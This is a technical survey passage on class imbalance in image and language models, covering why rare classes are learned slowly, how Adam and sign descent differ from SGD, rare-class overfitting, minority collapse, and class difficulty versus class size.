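Bachoc and colleagues prove lower bounds on training time that are much weaker than this experiment's results. To cover all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of the remaining distance, training takes at least $\frac{1}{\Lambda}\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}$, where $\Lambda$ is the largest curvature of the loss. The formula does not include class rarity, so the evidence that rarer classes take longer to catch up comes from experiments.

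The main experiment cut one class of CIFAR-10 to 1%, 10% or 30% of its 5,000 images and left the other nine unchanged. At 1%, ResNet-18's training accuracy on the reduced class stayed near zero for about 60 epochs. The table shows how many extra epochs the rare class needed to reach 90% training accuracy after overall training accuracy had reached 90%, as a percentage of the epochs overall accuracy took. It covers plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and AdamW, a variant of Adam. At 292%, for example, if overall accuracy reached 90% at epoch 20, the rare class got there at about epoch 78.

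| Network (parameters) | Optimiser | 1% kept | 10% kept | 30% kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MobileNetV2 (0.5 million) | SGD | 450% | 275% | 166% |
| MobileNetV2 (0.5 million) | AdamW | 326% | 310% | 214% |
| ResNet-18 (11 million) | SGD | 292% | 164% | 113% |
| ResNet-18 (11 million) | AdamW | 465% | 342% | 209% |
| ResNet-101 (42 million) | SGD | 145% | 90% | 64% |
| ResNet-101 (42 million) | AdamW | 220% | 192% | 172% |

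The delay grows as the class gets rarer and tends to be shorter for larger networks. Under SGD, it disappeared when 80% of the class's images were kept. At the 1% level, the delay barely affects overall accuracy because the rare class has only 50 of the 45,050 images.

### What the optimiser changes

Most language models are trained with Adam, which divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trace much of Adam's advantage over gradient descent to rare classes, which in a language model are rare tokens (words or pieces of words).

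They illustrate the problem with a toy example in which each class has its own weight $w_k$ and its own loss $\tfrac12 w_k^2$, and the total loss weights each class by its frequency. Gradient descent with step size $\alpha$ gives

$$w_k^{(t)} = (1-\alpha\pi_k)^t\,w_k^{(0)} .$$

Raising the step size much beyond $1/\pi_1$, where $\pi_1$ is the frequency of the largest class, makes that class's weight unstable. For CIFAR-10-LT, $1/\pi_1$ is about 2.5. At that step size, the largest class reaches its minimum in one update, while the smallest class's remaining error shrinks by 1% per update and takes about 460 updates to fall by 99%. Sign descent, a simplified stand-in for Adam, uses only the sign of each gradient, so every weight moves at the same speed however rare its class is.

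Kunstner and colleagues analysed a simple classifier trained on data where all examples of a class are identical. They proved that under gradient descent with very small steps, the loss of class $k$ falls like $1/(\pi_k t)$, where $\pi_k$ is the class's frequency and $t$ is training time. A class that is a hundred times rarer therefore takes a hundred times as long to reach the same loss. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that doesn't depend on the class's frequency.

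Their experiments support this. They added about 10,000 classes with five images each to the ten MNIST digit classes, so that half of the images belonged to very rare classes. Full-batch gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, while Adam made progress on both halves. On subsets of ImageNet, SGD and Adam did about equally well when classes were balanced, but SGD did worse when class sizes followed a $1/k$ curve.

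Whether rare classes fall behind also depends on the optimiser and batch size. In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter language model on 1.3 billion tokens with different batch sizes. With batches of 1,024 sequences, SGD did worse than Adam on tokens of every frequency, and worst on rare ones. With batches of 64 and carefully tuned settings, SGD matched Adam and the extra gap on rare tokens vanished, although the tokens were just as imbalanced. The small-batch run made 16 times as many updates on the same text. Training longer with large batches also narrowed SGD's gap, so SGD seems to be slow to learn rare tokens rather than unable to.

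*Provable Benefit of SignGD* (Yadav, Xie and Li, 2025) isolates the frequency-only phase with a model that has one logit per token and learns only how common each token is. It proves that the number of updates gradient descent needs grows almost in proportion to the number of tokens, while the number sign descent needs grows roughly with the square of the logarithm. The gradient for a token is the difference between its predicted and true frequency. With 10,000 tokens, it is at most about 0.0001 for a rare token at the start of training, compared with 0.096 for the smallest class of CIFAR-10-LT. Gradient descent therefore learns the frequencies quickly with ten classes but slowly with a large vocabulary.

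Sign descent kept its advantage only with large batches. In experiments with 10,000 tokens, it did worse than SGD at batch sizes of 64 and 1,024 and better at 32,768. The smallest class of CIFAR-10-LT, which makes up 0.4% of the images, shows why small batches are a problem. If a network already predicts this frequency correctly, sign descent lowers the class's logit by one full step after a batch of 128 with none of its images, and raises it by one full step after a batch with at least one. About 60% of batches have none, so the logit drifts downwards from its correct value. Adam reduces this effect by averaging gradients over many batches.

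Adam does not prevent the initial drop either. Mustapha and colleagues used Adam throughout and saw rare-class accuracy fall to zero. Bachoc and colleagues measured delays with AdamW that were as long, relative to overall progress, as those with SGD, though the delay in epochs may have been shorter because AdamW often reached 90% overall accuracy sooner. The drop occurs because the gradient in the first update lowers the logit of every class with a frequency below 10%, and an optimiser that evens out the size of updates lowers these logits even faster. The theorem of Kunstner and colleagues doesn't cover this phase because their classifier has no bias term. When they add one, the loss on rare classes rises before it falls.

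### When the high loss passes and when it lasts

The high loss on rare examples is usually temporary if the network is large enough to fit its training set and training continues well after overall accuracy levels off. This was the case for Yuan's networks on CIFAR-100-LT.

The loss on a rare class stays high if training stops too soon, which is easy to do by accident. Bachoc and colleagues trained a network on cars and trucks and stopped as soon as overall training accuracy passed 99%, after about 100 epochs, when the loss on cars was still high. Accuracy on cars took about 140 epochs to pass 99%. Since cars were 3% of the data, a network can be 99% accurate overall and still misclassify a third of them. A low learning rate, or large batches on a fixed amount of data, can have the same effect by leaving too little time for the slow phase. This may partly explain why Forouzesh and Thiran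 still found higher loss in smaller classes at the end of training.

More training does not help a rare class when the inputs do not separate the classes and the network cannot memorise individual examples. If each rare example looks just like a hundred frequent ones, the best prediction gives the rare class a probability of 1/101, and the loss on its examples stays at 4.6 however long training lasts.

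A single measurement of the loss can't distinguish these cases. In the ResNet-18 run with 50 images in the reduced class, its training accuracy was near zero at epoch 50, and a researcher who stopped there might have concluded that the network could not learn the class. Tracking the per-class loss over a longer run shows whether it has started to fall.

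## Why does a network that fits its rare examples still misclassify new ones?

Given enough updates, most large networks classify nearly all of their rare training examples correctly but still do much worse on new examples of the same classes. In *Understanding CNN Fragility When Learning With Imbalanced Data*, Dablain, Jacobson and colleagues (2022) measured both accuracies for ResNet-32, a 32-layer image network, on CIFAR-10-LT with an imbalance ratio of 100. The network correctly classified 48 of the 50 training images in the smallest class (96%), but only 62.3% of its 1,000 test images.

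They repeated the experiment with two other losses and two other datasets. Focal loss shrinks the loss on examples the network already classifies well, and the margin loss of Cao and colleagues requires larger margins for rarer classes. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CelebA contains photographs of faces, which the network had to sort into men and women with black hair. The imbalance ratio was 100 on SVHN and 20 on CelebA.

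| Dataset and loss | Largest class, training | Largest class, test | Smallest class, training | Smallest class, test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 98.2% | 94.1% | 96.0% | 62.3% |
| CIFAR-10, focal loss | 99.5% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 39.3% |
| CIFAR-10, margin loss | 98.4% | 94.1% | 100% | 72.9% |
| SVHN, cross-entropy | 99.8% | 98.1% | 100% | 61.5% |
| CelebA, cross-entropy | 99.9% | 99.1% | 94.4% | 76.2% |

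Accuracy drops 18 to 59 points from training to test in the smallest class, and less than 5 points in the largest. A general preference for frequent labels can't explain this gap on its own, because it would affect a rare class's training images as much as its test images. The explanation must involve something the network does only for the training images.

### A bound on the error of each class

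Cao and colleagues proved an upper bound on the test error of each class separately. They assume that the network classifies every training example correctly, and they define the training margin $\gamma_j$ of class $j$ as the smallest margin among its training examples. With high probability over the choice of training data, the error rate $L_j$ on new examples of the class satisfies

$$L_j \lesssim \frac{\sqrt{C/n_j}}{\gamma_j} + \frac{\log n}{\sqrt{n_j}},$$

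where $n_j$ is the number of training examples in the class, $n$ is the total number, and $C$ measures how complex the functions are that the network can represent. The symbol $\lesssim$ means that the inequality leaves out constant factors.

If two classes have equal margins, their bounds differ only through $\sqrt{n_j}$, so the bound for a class with 50 examples is $\sqrt{5000/50} = 10$ times as high as for a class with 5,000. In Forouzesh and Thiran's schedule, each hardness level halves the number of examples and so raises the bound by a factor of $\sqrt2$, which makes the bound at level 4 four times as high as at level 0. A larger margin compensates for fewer examples, and Cao and colleagues based their margin loss on this trade-off.

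An upper bound limits how bad the error can be, so a bound ten times as high doesn't imply ten times the error. In the cross-entropy run on CIFAR-10, the smallest class had 6.4 times the test error of the largest (37.7% against 5.9%). The bound is consistent with this gap but would also be consistent with equal errors.

The bound may also be too high to be informative for the smallest classes. On CIFAR-10-LT, $\log n$ is about 9.4. If the missing constant were 1, the second term alone would be 0.13 for the largest class and 1.33 for the smallest, which is above the maximum possible error rate of 1. Cao and colleagues note that the bound may not be tight, and that for large networks the error might fall like $1/n_j$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n_j}$, which would make the ratio between the two classes 100.

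The bound also doesn't identify what goes wrong inside the network. A class's error depends on more than its own number of examples. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) showed this by training networks on five images per rare class from CIFAR-10, or six from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. Accuracy on the rare classes was lower when the frequent classes had a thousand times as many images than when they had equally few. In the bound, only the margin and the slowly growing $\log n$ could account for this difference, and the bound doesn't predict how the frequent classes change a rare class's margin.

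### How fitting noise distorts the logits

Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, calculate that effect exactly for a simplified problem. It has two classes, and each example is a list of $d$ features. The features of a rare example are a fixed vector $\mu$ plus random noise, and those of a frequent example are $-\mu$ plus random noise. The classifier computes one logit,

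$$f(x) = \langle x, \beta\rangle + \beta_0 ,$$

and predicts the rare class if it is positive. Training picks the weights $\beta$ (with length 1) and the threshold $\beta_0$ that make the smallest training margin, $\kappa$, as large as possible. Logistic regression trained by gradient descent converges towards the same weight direction when a linear classifier can separate the classes.

With thousands of features, the noise in one example is almost at right angles to the noise in any other. Adding a little of an example's noise to the weights therefore raises that example's margin and hardly affects the rest. When the number of features $d$ is comparable to the number of training examples, the classifier can raise the margin of every training example this way. This doesn't help it classify new examples, because their noise is different.

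Lyu and colleagues proved how the result looks when both numbers are large. The margin of a new example follows a bell curve,

$$m = \rho\lVert\mu\rVert + y\beta_0 + G ,$$

where $y$ is $+1$ for the rare class and $-1$ for the frequent one, $G$ is standard normal noise, and $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between the learned weights and the true direction $\mu$. The margin of a training example follows $\max\{\kappa, m\}$. Every training example that would have fallen below $\kappa$, including those that would have been on the wrong side of the boundary, sits exactly at $\kappa$ instead.

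One of their simulations used 10,000 examples, 4,000 features, a signal strength $\lVert\mu\rVert$ of 1.75 and 15% rare examples. Solving their equations for these settings gives $\rho \approx 0.72$, $\beta_0 \approx -0.60$ and $\kappa \approx 0.94$, with these consequences:

| | Rare class | Frequent class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average margin on new examples | 0.67 | 1.86 |
| Training examples pushed up to $\kappa$ | 61% | 18% |
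| Training error | 0% | 0% |
| Test error | 25% | 3% |

The negative $\beta_0$ puts the decision boundary closer to the rare class. The number of features per example caps the average squared push that the classifier can give the training examples, and this shift in the boundary reduces the push needed for 85 examples in every 100 while increasing it for the other 15. At the solution, the total push is the same for both classes, so the average push on a rare example is $85/15 \approx 5.7$ times as large as on a frequent one. More of the rare class's training accuracy therefore comes from fitting noise and disappears on new data.

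By the same formula, both classes would have a test error of about 10% if $\beta_0$ were 0, and 4% if the weights also pointed exactly along $\mu$. So about 15 points of the rare class's 25% error come from the misplaced boundary and 6 from imprecise weights. More extreme imbalance makes the boundary worse. In simulations with 100 examples and 200 features, the rare class's error approached 100% as its share of the data approached zero.

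Lyu and colleagues examined the distribution of training logits on three real datasets. They passed CIFAR-10 images of dogs and deer through a pretrained network and trained only a linear classifier on its 512 output features, using 555 images, about 10% of them deer. The other two datasets were gene-activity measurements from blood cells and film reviews processed by the language model BERT. In all three, a bell curve cut off at the margin fitted the training logits, and the cut removed more of the rare class's curve.

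The proofs cover two classes with equal, uniform noise, and the extension to more classes is a conjecture with some experimental support. The proofs also take the features as given, but a network trained from scratch learns its features from the same few rare images, which gives it a second way to fit them.

### When the features themselves fit the training images

A network's last layer classifies each image from its feature vector, a list of 64 numbers in ResNet-32. Ye and colleagues found that a convolutional network produces different features for a rare class's training and test images, which they called feature deviation. They measured it as the distance between the average feature vector of the class's training images and that of its test images. The deviation moves the test images towards regions where their own class has a low logit.

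Suppose that most of the 50 truck images in CIFAR-10-LT show a truck from the front on a grey road. The network can learn features that respond to grey roads and still classify all 50 correctly. The 2,997 car images are too varied for such a shortcut to work on most of them. Traditional classifiers can't learn such features because they use features that someone chose in advance. Ye and colleagues write that traditional methods often under-fit rare classes, while convolutional networks over-fit them.

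*Dual Compensation Residual Networks for Class Imbalanced Learning* (2023) also finds that the distance between training and test averages grows as the number of training images falls. The test features of a rare class drift towards several similar frequent classes at once, so if trucks are rare, the network is likely to mistake a truck for one of the frequent classes that trucks resemble.

Some of this growth can occur without over-fitting. The average of $n$ images differs from the true class average by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, so an average over 50 images is ten times as far off as one over 5,000. A fair comparison uses the same number of training images from every class.

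The problem is worse for a measure based on ranges. *Efficient Augmentation for Imbalanced Deep Learning* (Dablain, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2022) measured how far each feature's test range, from smallest to largest value within a class, extends beyond its training range, and found a wider gap for rarer classes. But if a feature is normally distributed, the largest of 50 values is on average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 1,000 is about 3.2 above it. With 50 training and 1,000 test images, the test range would therefore extend about one standard deviation further at each end even if the network treated both sets identically. For the largest class, with 5,000 training images, it would usually not extend further at all.

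Better evidence comes from how the last layer uses the features. In their fragility study, Dablain and colleagues multiplied each feature by its weight to get its contribution to the logit. The largest contribution averaged 8.3 in the four rarest classes, compared with 2.6 in the six largest. For over 90% of the training images in the rarest four, the two largest contributions were enough to outscore the strongest competing class. The network therefore relied on a few features with very high values to recognise rare classes, and on more features with moderate values for frequent ones.

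If a new image lacks one of these few features, little else supports the correct class. Dablain and colleagues found that the strongest features had about the same average values in correctly classified test images as in training. In misclassified test images, many of the rare classes' strongest features were only about half as large. This comparison is partly circular, since an image with weak features is more likely to be misclassified. The difference in how many features the network uses is not circular in this way.

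### Minority collapse

A different failure happens in the last layer, which has a separate weight vector for each class. If two classes have the same vector, the network can't tell them apart.

On balanced data, long training usually leads to the opposite arrangement, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020 as neural collapse. All training images of a class end up with nearly the same feature vector, the class's weight vector points in the same direction, and the vectors of different classes are as far apart as possible. For $K$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is then $-1/(K-1)$, so the angle is 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten.

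Fang and colleagues explain this arrangement with a model that keeps only the last layer. They argue that a large network can give a training image almost any feature vector, so they replace everything below the last layer with a freely chosen vector $h_{k,i}$ for image $i$ of class $k$. The weight vectors $w_k$ form the rows of a matrix $W$, and the layer-peeled model is the problem

$$\min_{W,H}\ \frac1N\sum_{k}\sum_{i}\mathcal L(W h_{k,i},\,k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1K\sum_k\lVert w_k\rVert^2\le E_W,\quad \frac1K\sum_k\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_i\lVert h_{k,i}\rVert^2\le E_H .$$

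Here $\mathcal L$ is the cross-entropy loss and $N$ the number of images. The limits $E_W$ and $E_H$ stand in for weight decay, a penalty on large weights that most training runs include. Fang and colleagues proved that when the classes are equal in size, every solution has the symmetric arrangement.

Fang and colleagues then gave the frequent classes $R$ times as many images as the rare ones. As $R$ rises, the angles between the rare classes' vectors shrink, and beyond a threshold $R_0$ the vectors are identical, which they call minority collapse. The network then assigns equal probabilities to all the rare classes for any image, including the training images.

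Separating the rare classes uses some of the limited vector length and barely reduces the average loss. Suppose seven classes have 5,000 images each and three have 5 each. If the network can't tell the three rare classes apart, the loss on each rare image is at least $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. But the rare images are 0.04% of the data, so this adds only about 0.0005 to the average loss. Longer or better-placed vectors for the frequent classes can easily reduce the loss by more than that.

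The threshold falls when the length limits are tighter or when there are fewer rare classes. Fang and colleagues found the threshold numerically, and proved only that the rare vectors merge as $R$ goes to infinity. Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, later derived the exact threshold for a similar model that penalises length instead of capping it. In their model, the arrangement depends on the class sizes as well as the ratio, and it approaches the symmetric one if every class grows while the ratio stays constant.

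Fang and colleagues tested whether real networks collapse by training two kinds of image network, VGG and ResNet, on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST for 350 epochs, with 3, 5 or 7 of the ten classes frequent. The angles between the rare classes' vectors shrank to zero once $R$ was large enough. For a 13-layer VGG network, their theoretical model predicted the threshold accurately, and ten times as much weight decay made the collapse happen sooner.

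The thresholds can be very high, however. With seven frequent classes, the rare classes' vectors in ResNet-18 merged completely at a ratio of 5,000 on CIFAR-10 and 3,000 on Fashion-MNIST. Each frequent class had 5,000 images on CIFAR-10 and 6,000 on Fashion-MNIST, so each rare class had one image and two images respectively. Researchers seldom use classes this small, and at a ratio of 100 the rare classes' vectors may be too close together without having merged.

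In the model, oversampling (repeating the rare images during training) undoes the collapse. Repeating each image $w$ times has the same effect as having $w$ times as many images, and repeating them $R$ times should restore equal angles. In real networks, the angles between the rare vectors did widen as the number of repeats rose. On Fashion-MNIST at a ratio of 1,000, with five rare classes of six images each, the best choice of $w$ raised test accuracy on the rare classes from 20.3% to 57.2% for an 11-layer VGG network and from 34.3% to 53.5% for ResNet-18. With three rare classes, ResNet-18's accuracy on them rose only from 5.5% to 8.1%.

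Fang and colleagues tried 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 repeats and reported the result with the highest test accuracy, so these gains are somewhat optimistic. A thousand repeats never gave the best accuracy, although it should have restored the symmetric arrangement completely. Repetition separates the vectors but adds no new images of the class. The layer-peeled model cannot capture this limitation because it contains no images, and therefore no test set.

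Theoretical work by Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) has the same limit. *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* proves that dividing each example's loss by the size of its class restores the symmetric arrangement for any class sizes, assuming that all feature and weight vectors have length 1. It also covers classes with no training images, the case that minority collapse approaches as the imbalance ratio goes to infinity. The weight vectors of these classes all coincide, at right angles to those of the other classes.

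Li and colleagues describe this weighting as optimal for restoring neural collapse, but it does not reliably improve test accuracy. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem*, included it among their baselines on CIFAR-100-LT:

| Imbalance ratio | No weighting | Loss divided by class size | Weights that equalise the class losses |
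| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 45.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% |
| 100 | 41.6% | 38.2% | 47.9% |
| 200 | 36.8% | 25.3% | 43.1% |

The last column is their own method. They proved that a network can't reach the symmetric arrangement while its classes have unequal average losses, so they adjust the weights during training to bring these losses together. Their method beat the unweighted network by 6 to 7 points at every ratio. Dividing by class size did much worse than the unweighted network at ratios of 100 and 200, probably because huge weights on a few images make training unstable and encourage memorisation. The theorem of Li and colleagues applies to a network that has reached the minimum, but doesn't guarantee that training gets there.

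Minority collapse occurs in contrastive learning as well as with cross-entropy. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar features to images of the same class and different features to images of other classes. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) proves that collapse occurs there too when there is one frequent class and any number of equally rare ones, and gives an explicit condition that guarantees it.

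### Which explanations compete

Training accuracy helps distinguish minority collapse from over-fitting. A network whose rare vectors have merged misclassifies many of its rare training images because it cannot tell the rare classes apart, whereas an over-fitted network gets most of them right. The networks in the fragility study got between 94% and 100% of their rarest training images right, so full collapse can't explain their poor test accuracy. Collapse is a better explanation for networks with extreme imbalance ratios or strong weight decay. A researcher can check which case applies by measuring accuracy on the rare training images and the angles between the rare classes' vectors.

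The logit theory and feature deviation describe the same failure in different layers. In both cases, the network gives rare training images a high logit because of details that new images don't share. Lyu and colleagues show that the last layer can do this even when the features are fixed. In feature deviation, it happens in the layers below, where the network has far more freedom. The bound of Cao and colleagues is compatible with both, since it limits the total error, whichever layer it comes from.

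Researchers disagree more about how over-fitting begins. Ye, Zhan and Chao (2021), in *Procrustean Training for Imbalanced Deep Learning*, trace it to the early drop in rare-class accuracy, because the network then has to push the features of rare images across the boundary to correct its mistakes. If they are right, the order of learning causes part of the over-fitting, and a method that prevents the early drop should also improve accuracy on new images. If scarcity alone were responsible, preventing the drop would speed up training but leave final test accuracy about the same.

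Dablain and colleagues ran an experiment that indicates how much of the failure lies in each part of the network. They kept the lower layers of a network trained on imbalanced data and retrained only the last layer, using features of the full balanced training set. If the last layer were the whole problem, this should have restored the accuracy of a network trained on balanced data throughout. These are the accuracies on balanced test sets with cross-entropy loss:

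| Dataset | Trained on imbalanced data | Last layer retrained on balanced data | Trained on balanced data | Share of the loss recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.6% | 78.6% | 92.7% | 30% |
| SVHN | 83.3% | 85.6% | 94.9% | 20% |
| CelebA | 87.7% | 92.7% | 96.9% | 55% |

On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, most of the lost accuracy therefore comes from the features. Imbalance is not the only cause of that loss, because the network trained on balanced CIFAR-10 also saw four times as many images. The retrained last layer also used thousands of rare images that the imbalanced training set leaves out, an advantage that no real method has.

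## Is a rare class the same thing as a difficult class?

A rare class is usually harder to learn than a frequent one, but some rare classes are easy and some frequent ones are hard. Researchers disagree about how much of the difference in accuracy comes from class size.

Sinha, Ohashi and Nakamura (2022) argue in *Class-Difficulty Based Methods for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* that class size is only one of several causes of difficulty. Classes also differ in how varied their members are and how closely they resemble other classes. Most corrections for imbalance use image counts fixed before training, which assumes that a class is difficult because it has few examples. Sinha and colleagues argue that this assumption is often false, so these corrections favour some rare classes that don't need help and neglect some frequent ones that do.

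In subsampling experiments, removing training examples from a class makes the same test images harder to classify. To find out what else makes a class difficult, researchers have studied classes of equal size and exceptions to this trend in long-tailed data.

### Easy and hard classes at every size

When all classes in a dataset are the same size, class size can't explain why a classifier does better on some than on others. In *Identifying Key Challenges of Hardness-Based Resampling*, Pukowski and Osmani (2025) trained ResNet-18 on the full CIFAR datasets and measured recall, the share of a class's test images that the network classifies correctly. On CIFAR-10, recall averaged 95% but was 89% for cats. On CIFAR-100, recall was 95% for "motorcycle" and only 51% for "boy", although both classes have 500 training images. CIFAR-100 also has classes for girls, men, women and babies, which are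 often hard to tell apart from boys in a photograph 32 pixels wide.

With 100 test images per class, the standard error for "boy" is about 5 points, far too small to explain a gap of 44.

Subsampling can leave an easy class with fewer images than a hard one. CIFAR-100 numbers its classes alphabetically, and the usual schedule keeps fewer images of each successive class, so at an imbalance ratio of 100 it keeps about 300 images of boys and 54 of motorcycles. Weights inversely proportional to class size would give each motorcycle image more than five times the weight of each image of a boy, although motorcycles are much easier to recognise when both classes have all their training images.

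Sinha and colleagues found similar exceptions on ImageNet-LT when they trained ResNet-10, a ten-layer image network, with ordinary cross-entropy. Smaller classes tended to have lower accuracy, but accuracy was 45% on one class with 1,246 training images and 95% on another with 150. They chose these two classes as an illustration, so the pair doesn't show how common such reversals are. The larger class was still above the network's average accuracy of 35%.

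They propose to measure the difficulty of class $c$ directly, as

$$d_c = 1 - A_c ,$$

where $A_c$ is the network's current accuracy on held-out images of the class. They update $d_c$ after every epoch. Weights based on it gave lower test error on CIFAR-100-LT than weights based on class size, which supports their view that size is an imperfect stand-in for difficulty.

But $d_c$ combines all causes of difficulty, including rarity, so it can't show how much each contributes. It also requires a balanced held-out set. On CIFAR-100-LT, Sinha and colleagues set aside 50 images of every class, while the rarest class kept only four or five for training at an imbalance ratio of 100. Someone with a naturally rare class would seldom have ten times as many images to hold out as to train on.

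### Do hard classes need more images?

Sample complexity, the number of examples a classifier needs to reach a given accuracy, may connect rarity and difficulty. A difficult class needs many images, so it can be short of examples even when it has as many as the other classes. If this is right, a dataset with equal class sizes is not the best one when some classes are harder than others.

Suppose a classifier's error on new images of a class is $a/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of training images from that class and $a$ is larger for harder classes. Two classes, with $a = 7$ and $a = 3.5$, have 10,000 training images in total.

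| Images, harder class | Images, easier class | Error, harder class | Error, easier class | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 9.9% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| 6,135 | 3,865 | 8.9% | 5.6% | 7.3% |
| 8,000 | 2,000 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 7.8% |

The average error is lowest when class sizes are proportional to $a^{2/3}$ (second row), and the two errors are equal when sizes are proportional to $a^2$ (third row). Under these assumptions, choosing sizes to minimise the average error barely improves on equal sizes, and choosing them to make the two errors equal gives a worse average than equal sizes do.

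Pukowski and Osmani tested the idea on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They averaged each training image's margin over the whole of training, a measure known as the area under the margin (AUM), and then averaged the result over eight networks. A low value means that the image is hard. If $H_c$ is the mean AUM of class $c$ and $n_c$ its original size, the new size is

$$S_c = n_c\,\frac{\bar R + \alpha\,(R_c - \bar R)}{\bar R},\qquad R_c = \frac{1}{H_c},$$

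where $\bar R$ is the average of $R_c$ over all classes and $\alpha$ controls how strongly the sizes differ. For example, three classes of 5,000 images with mean AUMs of 10, 10 and 5 would get 3,750, 3,750 and 7,500 images with $\alpha = 1$, and 2,500, 2,500 and 10,000 with $\alpha = 2$.

To shrink an easy class, they removed its easiest images. To enlarge a hard class, they repeated existing images or used SMOTE, which makes a new example by interpolating between two similar ones of the same class. In the first version of the paper, this resampling had almost no effect. Eight combinations on each dataset enlarged the hard classes, and none changed their average recall by more than half a percentage point. Removing easy images without enlarging the hard classes lowered the hard classes' average recall by 0.8 points on CIFAR-100, which was within the margin of error. Removing 552 CIFAR-100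 images that were likely to have wrong labels didn't change the conclusion.

They suspected that copies and interpolations were too similar to the images the network already had. In a 2026 revision, retitled *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling*, they added images from a diffusion model, which generates images from random noise. Choosing the hardest of these images for the hard classes narrowed the gap in average recall between easy and hard classes from 0.043 to 0.029 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.165 to 0.138 on CIFAR-100. Average recall over all classes also rose on both datasets. Duplication still did little to narrow the gap, and on CIFAR-100 it lowered average recall.

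The difference between the two versions therefore comes mainly from the new images. Hard classes benefited from more images, as long as these weren't near-copies of the old ones, but two-thirds of the gap remained on CIFAR-10 and five-sixths on CIFAR-100.

Part of the gain may also have come from the network predicting the hard classes more often. It would then have put more images of other classes into the hard ones, which would explain why the gap in precision (the share of predictions of a class that are correct) widened. This can't be the whole explanation, because average recall rose. The diffusion model had learned from complete, balanced datasets, so these results do not show how well a generator would do with only 50 images of a class.

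Stronger evidence comes from smaller datasets. Pukowski and Osmani removed the easiest images from CIFAR-10, either taking the same share from every class or ranking all images together regardless of class. Ranking them together made the class sizes unequal. When half the dataset was gone, the easiest class had lost over 60% of its images and the hardest only 20%. With 70% of the images removed, the unequal dataset gave an overall accuracy 3 points higher than the balanced one of the same size, and cut the gap in recall across classes from 0.35 to 0.1.

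All of these results depend on the measure of hardness. On CIFAR-100, ranking classes by AUM gave a poor match to ranking them by recall. When the researchers removed the easiest 20% of images, using another common measure instead of AUM changed the choice of images by more than 40% on CIFAR-10 and more than 30% on CIFAR-100.

### Making images hard without making them rare

Besides halving class sizes, Forouzesh and Thiran used two other methods to make classes of Tiny ImageNet harder.

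One method varies how diverse a class is while keeping its size fixed. Every class has 400 images, but a class at hardness level $h$ has $400/2^{4-h}$ distinct photographs, and the rest are rotated, flipped or otherwise altered copies. The reasoning is that 16 pictures of 16 different cats are harder to learn than 16 versions of one picture. The table compares the result with the halving experiment.

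| Hardness level | Distinct photographs when size varies | Distinct photographs when diversity varies | Versions of each photograph when diversity varies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 400 | 25 | 16 |
| 1 | 200 | 50 | 8 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 4 |
| 3 | 50 | 200 | 2 |
| 4 | 25 | 400 | 1 |

In both experiments, training loss rose and confidence fell as the hardness level increased. A class with 25 distinct photographs was therefore among the hardest to fit when it had no other images, but among the easiest when altered copies brought it up to 400 images. Both experiments trained the same kind of network for the same number of epochs.

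So having few distinct photographs doesn't by itself make a class hard to fit. In the halving experiment, the small classes were also outnumbered, so they had less influence on each update. When its photographs are copied, a small class has as much influence as any other, and the network sees some version of each of them 16 times per epoch. Any wrong labels may have added to the contrast, because they would have made up a larger share of the small classes.

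The ranking would probably reverse on new images, because a network learns more about school buses from 400 different examples than from 25, but Forouzesh and Thiran give no test accuracy by class to confirm this. Still, a class can be both easy to fit and hard to generalise from because its training images are too alike. Calling a class "difficult" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies whether that means on training images or new ones.

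The other method moves images towards the decision boundary. The true boundary is unknown, so the researchers used that of DeiT, a pretrained image model that they had fine-tuned to 91% test accuracy on Tiny ImageNet. They altered each image $x$ to

$$\tilde x = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x \ell),$$

where $\ell$ is the model's loss on the image. The formula shifts every pixel value by a small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. A higher hardness level means a larger $\epsilon$. They kept only altered images that the model still classified correctly, because the aim was to make images harder without changing their class.

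If $\epsilon$ is too large, most images cross the boundary and drop out, leaving only those that were already very easy. This limited how large an $\epsilon$ the researchers could use, and loss varied less across levels than in the other two experiments. The filter may also have introduced some imbalance, because it removes more images at larger $\epsilon$. The hardest classes could have ended up smaller unless the researchers evened out the sizes afterwards.

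All three methods raised loss and lowered confidence. High loss on a rare class is therefore weak evidence that its size is the cause, because low similarity among its members or closeness to another class has the same effects. The balanced-data results are consistent with this, since "boy" has as many images as the other classes but is close to several of them.

### Types of hardness

The scheme by Seedat et al. classifies individual examples and has three main categories.

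Mislabelled examples have the wrong label for their content. The error can be equally likely for all classes, more likely between some pairs of classes, or dependent on the image, as when someone labels a blurry car as a truck.

Outliers come from outside the distribution that produced the rest of the data. They may be close to it, like a photograph with added noise, or far from it, like a picture of a dog in a set of handwritten digits.

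Atypical examples are valid but unusual, such as an object seen from a strange angle. They come from a low-probability region of the same distribution as the other data. One may want to remove an outlier, but an atypical example could be a reason to collect more like it.

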